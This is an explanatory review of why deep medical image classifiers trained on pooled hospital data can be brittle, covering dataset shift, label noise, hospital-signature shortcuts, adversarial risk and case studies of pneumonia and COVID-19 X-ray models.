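# Label noise, dataset shift and the robustness of deep classifiers trained on pooled hospital data

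## Pooled training data, dataset shift, label noise and adversarial perturbations

A medical classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", to a patient's image or record. A deep classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with up to millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using labelled cases. Pooled training means training one classifier on the combined data of several hospitals or datasets. Developers pool data because few hospitals have enough labelled cases of their own, and they usually expect the added variety to make the classifier more dependable.

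Hospitals differ in how common a disease is among their patients, in their equipment, and in their rules for assigning labels. A network can learn these differences along with the signs of disease, and then do well on new patients from the same hospitals and badly elsewhere. People call such a classifier brittle. They also call a classifier brittle if an imperceptible change to an image flips its output, but a classifier can have either weakness without the other.

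### How developers train a deep classifier

Developers divide their labelled cases into three parts, which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe as follows. The training set fixes the weights, the validation set shows during training whether the network has begun to fit peculiarities of the training cases, and the test set gives a final measure on cases the network has not met. (In practice teams go back to the same test set again and again, and its results drift towards optimism.)

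For each image $x$ the network computes a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, which one can read as a probability of disease. A loss function $L$ measures how far the score lies from the recorded label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training cases small:

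$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

At each step, the computer calculates how the loss on a small batch of cases would change with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. For example, Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, trained an 18-layer network on 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half with pneumonia and half without. They shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and ran up to 50 passes through the training set.

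The training loss is calculated using only the image's pixels and its recorded label. A classifier can therefore lower the loss as much by relying on a white letter in the corner of the film as by relying on a cloudy patch in the lung, if both occur with the label equally often. Incorrect labels also carry the same weight as correct ones.

### Why developers pool hospitals

Labels are expensive because an expert has to read each image or a laboratory has to confirm the diagnosis. Patients with rare diseases are also scarce, and *The use of machine learning in rare diseases*, a review of published studies, calls for institutions to collaborate to build large enough datasets. Small hospitals face the same shortage of patients even for common conditions.

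The other motive for pooling is wider validity. If all the training images come from one machine and one town, nothing in training stops the network from relying on their peculiarities. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* recommends training data that vary in age, ethnicity, equipment maker, image settings and patient posture. This recommendation is sensible, and pooling is the obvious way to follow it.

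The benefit of pooling hospital data depends on what differences the extra cases introduce. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) describes pooling as a way to reach a critical mass of data, but adds that differences between scanners reduce the value of the merged set. In the literature cited by *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), pooling combined with statistical matching of patients has improved generalisation, but extra data have sometimes made a model worse.

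### The pooled distribution and three kinds of shift

Let $P_h(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of images and labels at hospital $h$, that is, how often each combination of image and label turns up there. If a fraction $a_h$ of the training cases comes from hospital $h$, the pool has the distribution

$$P(x,y)=\sum_h a_h\,P_h(x,y),\qquad \sum_h a_h=1.$$

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals contribute 1,000 chest X-rays each. Hospital A is a specialist chest centre, where 800 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. Hospital B is a screening clinic, where 50 of the 1,000 do. Each hospital has a weight of ½, so the disease frequency in the pool is 42.5%, compared with 80% at Hospital A and 5% at Hospital B.

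Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the one in use. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Data from a hospital outside the pool will normally be out-of-distribution. Data from hospital B alone are also out-of-distribution, strictly speaking, because a developer who trains on the pool and then installs the classifier only at B has changed the weights $a_h$ from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1.

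A joint distribution factors as $P(y\mid x)P(x)$ or as $P(x\mid y)P(y)$, and the common kinds of dataset shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the relation of label to input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as its usual causes in medicine. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used with the 1.5-tesla scanners of ordinary clinics. They call a change of machine "acquisition shift" and a change of patients "population shift". Covariate shift can do harm even though the correct answer for each image stays the same, because the network has fitted $P(y\mid x)$ only where it had training images, and nothing guarantees its behaviour on images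 unlike them.

In prevalence shift, the frequency of the disease, $P(y)$, changes, but diseased and healthy cases look as they did before, so $P(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. Hospitals A and B are an example if their machines, labelling rules and typical cases are alike. Prevalence shift changes the right answer for a doubtful image. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the shadow multiplies the odds of disease by four. At A the odds rise from 4 to 16, a probability of 94%. At B they rise from 1/19 to 4/19, a probability of 17%. If the new disease frequency is known, Castro and colleagues give a fairly simple repair, which is to weight each training case by the ratio of its label's frequency in use to that label's frequency in training.

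Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, defines annotation shift as a change in the label that staff assign given the patient's true state. For example, two hospitals may use different thresholds for moving a borderline image into a more severe category, so the same image would receive different labels. Defining annotation shift as any change in $P(y\mid x)$ would be too broad, because in the faint shadow example that probability moved from 94% to 17% without any change in how doctors label. Usually nobody observes the true state, so annotation shift has to be inferred from indirect signs. It is also the hardest of the three to repair. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy other than recalibrating the labels or reading some of the cases again.

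Hospitals rarely differ in only one respect. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a skin-condition classifier on 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American cases and 12.86 on the Colombian ones. Their statistical tests found differences in the patients' ages, in the frequency of certain conditions among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images themselves. It matters which kinds of shift are present because, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes, methods that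 work against a change of equipment fail against a change of prevalence.

### Hospital signatures and shortcuts

Combining hospitals adds a difficulty that no single hospital has. The pooled distribution implies

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h w_h(x)\,P_h(y\mid x),\qquad w_h(x)=\frac{a_hP_h(x)}{\sum_g a_gP_g(x)},$$

where $w_h(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ came from hospital $h$. The best prediction on the pool is a blend of the hospitals' own best predictions, and the blend depends on how well the image gives away its origin.

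A hospital signature is any property of the data that reveals which hospital it came from, such as contrast, staining or text markers. *Noise Injection* (2025) points out that each institution may use its own scanners, positioning views and image processing, and *RadEdit* (2023) lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the properties that change with the equipment or protocol. One can check for a signature by training a second classifier to predict the hospital from the image. If it beats chance on images it wasn't trained on, the two hospitals' images differ, though the difference may be medical, such as one hospital having sicker patients.

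If the images carry no signature of their hospital, the best pooled prediction for the faint shadow discussed earlier is 75%, which is wrong at both hospitals. If hospital A prints a letter on its films and hospital B does not, a network can learn to predict 94% for films with the letter and 17% for films without it. These predictions are right at both hospitals and lower the training loss. But if the network is then used at a third hospital, a screening clinic that prints the same letter, it will predict 94% for the shadow when the correct prediction is 17%.

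The letter has become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease. This shortcut exists only because the hospitals differ in both their label frequencies and their image signatures. If the hospitals had equal disease frequencies, comparable patients and the same labelling rules, the letter would carry no information about the label. Without a signature, the network could not tell the hospitals apart, even if their disease frequencies differed. In the invented pool, the rule "letter means diseased, no letter means healthy" is right for 800 patients at A and 950 at B, or 87.5% of the pool, without using any information from the lungs. Real networks also learn such features, and *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) mentions hospital-specific markers among the known examples.

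### Label noise and interpolation

Label noise means training labels that differ from the true or intended label. With uniform noise, every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong, whatever the image shows. With systematic noise, errors depend on the disease, the reader or the image, as when one reader regularly misses early tumours. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, regard noise that depends on the image as the more realistic model of human error. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes asymmetric errors as more common in cancer datasets.

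The kind of label noise affects what a network can recover. Let $p$ be the true probability of disease for some image. Uniform noise, which flips each label with probability $\eta$, changes this to $(1-\eta)p+\eta(1-p)$. If $\eta$ is below ½, the result lies on the same side of ½ as $p$, so with enough data the more frequent label is still the right one. If readers instead miss a fifth of the diseased cases and make no other errors, $p$ becomes $0.8p$. An image with a true probability of 0.6 is then labelled as diseased with probability 0.48, so the more frequent label is wrong however many cases one collects.

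Hibi and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels to imitate several readers or institutions labelling independently. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the corrupted training sets, the plain network reached 0.65 to 0.79. Adding a loss term that penalises different outputs for two altered copies of the same image raised this to 0.75 to 0.84. They found no significant difference between random and systematic errors in how fast AUC fell. This finding offers limited reassurance because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every probability by 0.8 would not change it. They also warn that a bias shared by all readers is nearly impossible to correct with such methods.

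Annotation shift and label noise overlap in pooled data. A hospital with a strict labelling threshold applies its own rule consistently, but some of its labels are systematic errors relative to a common definition. The pool then contains near-identical borderline images with opposite labels. If the images also contain features that identify the hospital, the network can use those features to fit both labelling rules.

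Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Large networks can do this. An 18-layer network of the type that Hibi and colleagues used has about eleven million weights, and they had only 1,000 training images. A network that has memorised errors sometimes does badly on new cases, but researchers have found cases, both in theory and in experiments, where accuracy on new in-distribution data stays high. They call this benign overfitting. Small perturbations can still cause such a network to make errors. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that with enough training data, interpolating label noise guarantees adversarial vulnerability.

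### Worst-case changes to a single input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to one input, chosen to make the classifier err. In the standard method, the attacker uses the same calculus as training but holds the weights fixed, working out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker then shifts every pixel by the permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a typical limit of 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

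Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a misclassified point within a set distance. Let $y^*(x)$ be the true label of $x$, let $r$ be the distance, and let $f$ now stand for the final label instead of the score. Then, as Paleka and Sanyal write it in slightly different symbols,

$$R_{\text{adv},r}(f)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\text{there is a } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le r \text{ and } f(z)\neq y^*(x)\big].$$

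With $r=0$ this is the ordinary error rate, and it can only grow as $r$ grows. Compare it with the error under dataset shift, where $Q$ is the distribution at the new hospital:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

The first formula keeps $P$ and evaluates the classifier on the worst image in the neighbourhood of each patient's image, however unlikely a camera or scanner is to produce it. The second replaces $P$ with $Q$ and takes a plain average over the patients the classifier encounters.

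A classifier can fail only under dataset shift. Suppose every diseased image in the pool comes from a hospital that prints a white block in a black corner, and every healthy image comes from a hospital that leaves the corner black. The classifier averages the brightness of the corner on a scale from 0 to 1 and outputs "diseased" above 0.5. It makes no errors on the pool. A perturbation of at most 0.02 per pixel can only lower the average from 1 to 0.98 or raise it from 0 to 0.02, so the adversarial risk at that distance is also zero. At a new hospital that prints the block on every image, the classifier labels every patient diseased. If a tenth of the patients there are ill, it is wrong about the nine tenths who are healthy.

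*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that gives the correct label everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it repeats the wrong label. In a simple example, each patient is represented by a single measurement spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are 100 mislabelled training points at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. A new patient has probability zero of landing exactly on one of these points, so the ordinary error is zero. It is also zero at any other hospital where the measurements have a different smooth distribution and the labels follow the same rule. Yet every patient lies within 0.005 of a mislabelled point, so the adversarial risk at that distance is 1. Real networks make errors beyond isolated points, and Sanyal and colleagues observe that they are much more vulnerable than memorised errors alone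 would make them. But the construction proves that good average performance, at the training hospitals or elsewhere, puts no limit on the adversarial risk.

Equipment can affect adversarial risk without any loss of information. In an example from *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube and the label depends on whether one coordinate exceeds ½. The perfect classifier has zero ordinary error and an adversarial risk of $2r$, the share of inputs within $r$ of the boundary. Halving the contrast limits the deciding coordinate to the range from ¼ to ¾. The perfect classifier still has zero ordinary error, but twice as many inputs lie within $r$ of the boundary, so its adversarial risk rises to $4r$.

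### Random noise as a weaker test

A third test adds random noise, such as the grain of a poor exposure, to each image and counts the errors. It is easy to run but much weaker than the adversarial test. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who can shift each pixel by 4/255 chooses the signs so that every shift moves the sum in the same direction, for a total of about 0.79. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.0035. The adversarial change is larger by a factor of 224, the square root of the number of pixels.

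Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this holds well beyond the simple sum. For an input with $d$ dimensions, random noise has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label, provided the boundary between the classes is not too sharply curved. For their networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of colour photographs, the factor is about 400. They also studied an intermediate case, in which the attacker can search only within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor is then $\sqrt{d/m}$, so it falls to 10 when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. Measurements on four networks agreed closely with this formula. A classifier that labels grainy images correctly may therefore still make an error after a very small change in a direction that random noise almost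 never takes.

Adversarial robustness does imply robustness to random noise of the same size, because if no perturbation of size $r$ changes the output, then no random noise of that size does either. More generally, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) states that worst-case robustness over a set of changes is a lower bound on robustness to everything in the set, but that naturally occurring shifts do not fit the distances used to define such sets. A change of scanner may alter every pixel by far more than 4 steps in 255, and so fall outside any guarantee. For that reason *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), a benchmark of models for tissue slides, measures controlled image perturbations separately from differences in scanner, staining and patients.

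Protecting a classifier against adversarial perturbations can make it less robust to dataset shift. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds perturbed images to the training data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simple model with two features: a true feature that always matches the label, and a shortcut that matches it only in most training cases. When large perturbations were permitted, training on perturbed data increased reliance on the shortcut if the shortcut was easier to separate, and reduced it if the true feature was easier. The perturbations often helped when the shortcut was moderately unreliable. The model was a linear classifier on synthetic data, so the results are evidence that these effects can occur, but do not show how often they occur in hospitals.

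### AUC and worst-group accuracy

Each of these tests still requires a metric, and an average over pooled data can hide a complete failure on one group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a set of groups. Here, each combination of hospital and true label is a group. Suppose a classifier gives the following results for hospitals A and B.

| Hospital and true label | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
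|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| A, healthy | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| B, diseased | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| B, healthy | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,821 | 91% |

The overall accuracy is 91% and the worst-group accuracy is 20%. The worst group makes up 2.5% of the pool, so misclassifying all 50 of its patients would lower overall accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

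AUC is no better a measure here. If the classifier outputs only "yes" or "no", its AUC is the average of the share of diseased patients it flags (770 of 850) and the share of healthy patients it does not flag (1,051 of 1,150), which is 0.91. The same calculation gives 0.78 within hospital A and 0.59 within hospital B, the latter not far above chance. The pooled figure is higher than both because about 78% of the pairs it counts compare a diseased patient from A with a healthy one from B, and telling the hospitals apart is enough to rank those pairs correctly. The rule that uses only the printed letter has a pooled AUC of 0.88, an AUC of exactly 0.5 inside each hospital, and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

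AUC has the advantage of depending on the ranking of cases and not on the threshold for raising an alarm, as *CleanPatrick* (2025) notes of its own metrics. But AUC computed on pooled cases doesn't measure what doctors need, since each doctor has to rank the patients of one hospital. Plain accuracy can mislead even within a hospital. The classifier is right about 94% of patients at B and 88% at A, yet at B it misses four out of five people with the disease.

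Worst-group accuracy is often imprecise because the worst group is often small. If a classifier gets 10 of 50 cases right, the margin of sampling error is about 11 percentage points either way. The metric also covers only the groups somebody thought to define, at hospitals that supplied test data.

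## Pneumonia and COVID-19 X-rays: classifiers that recognise the hospital

The invented pool of a specialist chest centre and a screening clinic closely resembles a real dataset. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and the Indiana University network 3,807. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana.

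They trained the same 121-layer network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. All of a patient's images went into the same part of the data, so no classifier met a training patient again in the test. The Indiana images served only for testing. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
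| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained classifier scored 0.931 on new patients from its own two hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana. Within each of its own hospitals, pooling brought little or no improvement. The joint classifier scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai, against 0.802 for the one trained only there, and 0.733 at NIH, against 0.750 for the one trained only there. The improvement appears only when the test set mixes the two hospitals, so a developer who saw only the 0.931 would overestimate the benefit of pooling.

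These figures show that the pooled test score was a bad guide to performance anywhere else, including within each of the two hospitals that made up the pool. They do not show that pooling did harm at Indiana. The joint classifier had the highest AUC of the three there, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the margins of error overlap widely.

### How the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.86

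Suppose a classifier ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a score of 1 and every NIH image a score of 0. Let $s$ be the share of diseased images that come from Mount Sinai, and $t$ the share of healthy images that come from NIH. The classifier ranks a random pair of one diseased and one healthy image correctly if the diseased image is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, which has probability $st$. If both come from the same hospital, the scores tie and count half. If the diseased image is from NIH and the healthy one from Mount Sinai, the ranking is wrong and counts nothing. So

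$$\text{AUC}=st+\tfrac12\big[s(1-t)+(1-s)t\big]=\frac{s+t}{2}.$$

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 images labelled as pneumonia, so $s$ is about 0.915. NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 images without that label, so $t$ is about 0.799. The mean of $s$ and $t$ is 0.857.

Zech and colleagues ran this trivial classifier on their test images and got 0.861. The small difference arises because pneumonia labels were slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the hospital's full collection. Their published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that nearly 36% of those test images carried the label.

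One can take the arithmetic a step further. About 73% of all diseased–healthy pairs match a diseased Mount Sinai image with a healthy NIH image, 18% lie within Mount Sinai and 7% within NIH. Imagine a classifier that always puts Mount Sinai above NIH, and that ranks patients inside each hospital exactly as well as the joint classifier did. Its AUC would be

$$0.731+0.184\times0.805+0.068\times0.733\approx0.929,$$

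almost the published 0.931. This doesn't prove that the network worked that way, since diseased patients at Mount Sinai may also have looked sicker than healthy patients at NIH. But it does mean that the headline figure required no better reading of lungs than the 0.805 and 0.733 measured inside the hospitals.

The network certainly could tell the hospitals apart. When the researchers trained a copy of it to name the hospital, it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One giveaway was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to distinguish left from right. Removing the markers would probably not have helped much. The researchers divided the network's last layer into a grid of 49 image regions, and on average about 36 of them, each taken alone, identified an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. (A region in the last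 layer also draws on the surrounding parts of the picture, so this is weaker evidence than a test on separate crops would be.)

Training on a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another copy of the network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from in-patient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through images by hand.

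### Changing only the gap in pneumonia rates

The three hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also built five artificial pools. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of about 5% and equal rates for men and women. The pools differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. In the table, the column for the hospital alone comes from the formula above, and the last two columns give the measured AUCs.

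| Pneumonia rate at NIH | At Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Pooled test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pooled hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the classifier did as well on Indiana's X-rays as on the pooled hospitals' own. As the rates moved apart, in either direction, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The hospital signatures were just as visible in the balanced pool, but they did not help predict the label there.

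The rise in the pooled score is well established, but the fall at Indiana is less certain, again because it rests on 39 cases. The 95% interval there runs from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced pool and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most extreme one. The reason for the fall is also unclear, because a shortcut that added the same amount to every Indiana score would not change the ranking, and so would not change the AUC. Presumably either the network learned less about lungs because it could rely heavily on the hospital signature, or some Indiana images looked more like Mount Sinai's than others did. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

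The labels also differed. Zech and colleagues used a looser rule at Mount Sinai, where their text-reading program counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai images also came from in-patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The 34.2% pneumonia rate there therefore reflects both a real difference in patients and annotation shift. The artificial pools equalised the pneumonia rates, but the labelling rules still differed between hospitals.

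### COVID-19 collections with one source for each label

If every diseased image comes from one source and every healthy image from another, then $s=t=1$ and the source alone gives an AUC of exactly 1. Many early COVID-19 classifiers used such training sets. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, called this near worst-case confounding and rebuilt a typical training set. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of journal figures and web images, and its 112,120 negative ones came from NIH.

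They also assembled a second pool that looked much better, because both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain and one research team published both. However, the negatives came from a single hospital, and the positives came from several hospitals over a different period. Classifiers trained on the first pool did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Classifiers trained on the Spanish pool also did well on images from that pool and poorly on the other, so taking both classes from one region was not enough to make the classifiers generalise.

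Simpler networks, which might be expected to pick up fewer incidental details, showed the same gap. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They checked this because the task itself might have changed between datasets, since a patient can test positive for COVID-19 in the laboratory and have a normal-looking X-ray, whereas journals tend to print striking cases.

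They then changed the suspected features directly. In one test, they swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four moved the negative image's score further than the markers had, and none moved the positive image's score further. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to sit in positive images, also raised the predicted odds. These tests on individual images show that the classifier could respond to markers and posture, but they do not measure how often such features decided the result.

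Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, cropped the images to the lungs to remove most letters and arrows. They trained a classifier on COVID-19 images from a German hospital and images of other pneumonias from NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. An AUC of 0.38 is worse than chance, so the features the classifier had learned tended to indicate the wrong class at the new sources. When both classes of training images came from Valencia, the corresponding AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. Further training on 80 images of each class from two of the new sources improved accuracy at those sources, but the team could not establish whether the classifier was now using signs of disease or new shortcuts.

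A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is good evidence that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but stable accuracy is weak evidence against one, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient posture differed between positive and negative images in both of their pools, so a classifier relying on posture would keep some of its accuracy when tested on the other pool. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could work almost everywhere. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects the tube will look accurate at any hospital that treats the condition, but it will be useless for patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

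### Detective models for contrast and sharpness

All of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that had already been trained. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) wanted to check a collection of X-rays before any classifier was trained on it, and to look for features that cropping cannot remove, such as contrast and sharpness. These vary with the machine and its software, and they affect every pixel, including those that show the disease.

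Their "detective" is a network that recognises only one such property. To make one, they took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings from a Boston hospital, split them at random into two equal groups, and altered the contrast of every image in one group. They then trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because all of the X-rays were normal and the split was random, the network could tell the groups apart only by their contrast. They made a second detective in the same way for sharpness.

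A detective must pass two tests to qualify. The first uses COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The detective should fail to separate the two groups, with an AUC near 0.5, which would indicate that it does not respond to COVID-19 itself. In the second test, the researchers add the contrast or sharpness change to the positive images only, and the AUC should rise to nearly 1. If they add it to the negative images instead, the AUC should fall to nearly 0, which is equally good separation with the labels reversed. Detectives built on five network designs scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on the first test and 1.00 or 0.00 on the second.

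The qualified detectives were then tested on other collections. On COVIDx, a widely available public pool, the sharpness detective separated COVID-19 from non-COVID-19 images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained on COVID-19 labels. On three collections curated by medical institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether this warning predicted performance on other collections. They trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, two sets of similar size. The COVIDx classifier scored 1.00 on test images from its own dataset and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three medical collections. The Henry Ford classifier scored 0.78 on its own dataset and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same three collections. A developer who chose the classifier with the higher score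 on its own dataset would have picked the one that did much worse on the medical collections.

The method has some weaknesses. The researchers state that an AUC significantly different from 0.5 reveals a shortcut, yet they pass collections with scores of 0.45 and 0.56 whose confidence intervals exclude 0.5. With thousands of images, almost any difference is statistically significant, so somebody has to decide how large a departure from 0.5 matters. The first examination also assumes that the Henry Ford images contain no contrast or sharpness shortcut. That is plausible given how the hospital collected them, but a weak shortcut there would be hard to notice. A clean result also applies only to the property that the detective tests for.

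The contrast detective separated real X-rays from convincing synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 because the scores can be reversed. If a developer added synthetic images of a rare disease to a pooled dataset, a classifier could learn to use their contrast as a shortcut for detecting the disease.

### Attention heads that fix on printed text

Neither the marker swap nor the detectives show which part of a network picks up a marker. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for such a part in a transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into small square patches, here 196 of them. Their network had 12 layers, each with 12 units called attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the patches that determine how much of each patch's information it passes on.

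On the first X-ray the researchers examined, one attention head placed 34.6% of its weight on a single patch, in a corner where the hospital had printed text. No other head in the network put more than 12.4% on one patch. The researchers then ran the network on 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and counted an image as affected if the head gave patches in the top left corner, on average, more than twice the weight of those in the centre. By this measure, 123 images (62%) were affected. When they painted over the corner with texture from its surroundings, the weight on the lungs rose by half in the affected images and stayed the same in the others. They found heads with similar behaviour in two other transformers, and the original head behaved the same way on 79% of 200 NIH images.

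Further training on X-rays barely changed this. After the researchers adjusted all 12 layers, 121 of the 123 affected images were still affected, though the training used only 200 images.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched the head off in a version of the network trained to diagnose X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others, so the head's response to text made no detectable difference. Switching off three suspect heads together changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that the network stores the information about the text redundantly, so other heads compensate for those switched off, and that tests of a network's output cannot detect the problem.

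That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The results fit just as well if the printed text had little influence on the diagnosis. They discovered the head in a network that had trained on ordinary photographs and had never learned to diagnose anything, so the head cannot have started out as a shortcut for disease. It appears to respond to small areas of high local contrast, which include printed letters. The study does show that a network can have a text detector before it trains on any X-rays. The network could then use that detector if text and disease are correlated in the training pool. Testing whether a trained classifier does so requires changing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

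### Training against a second network

A developer who knows of a confounder (a property associated with both the image and the label) can try to train a classifier whose score does not depend on it. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did this for the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually enters through the back when a patient is well enough to stand at a fixed machine, while portable machines send it through the front. Since hospitals use portable machines for sicker patients, front-to-back images normally show more disease. In the Stanford training data, however, only 2.1% of front-to-back images had a pneumonia label, against 3.9% of back-to-front ones. A classifier that learns the Stanford pattern should therefore do worse elsewhere.

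The method uses a second network, which the researchers call the adversary, to predict the beam direction from a single number, the classifier's pneumonia score. The term is unrelated to adversarial perturbations, since nobody alters the images.

1. The classifier trains in the ordinary way until it predicts pneumonia well.
2. Its weights stay fixed while the adversary trains for one pass through the data. If back-to-front images tend to get higher scores, the adversary will learn to guess the direction better than chance.
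3. The adversary trains for another full pass, with the classifier still fixed.
4. Now the adversary's weights stay fixed and the classifier makes one small adjustment, on a single batch of images, to lower its own loss and raise the adversary's.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the adversary can do no better than chance and the classifier still predicts pneumonia well.

If $v_i$ is the beam direction of image $i$ and $g$ is the adversary, the quantity that the classifier lowers in step 4 is the sum over the batch of

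$$L(f(x_i),y_i)-L(g(f(x_i)),v_i).$$

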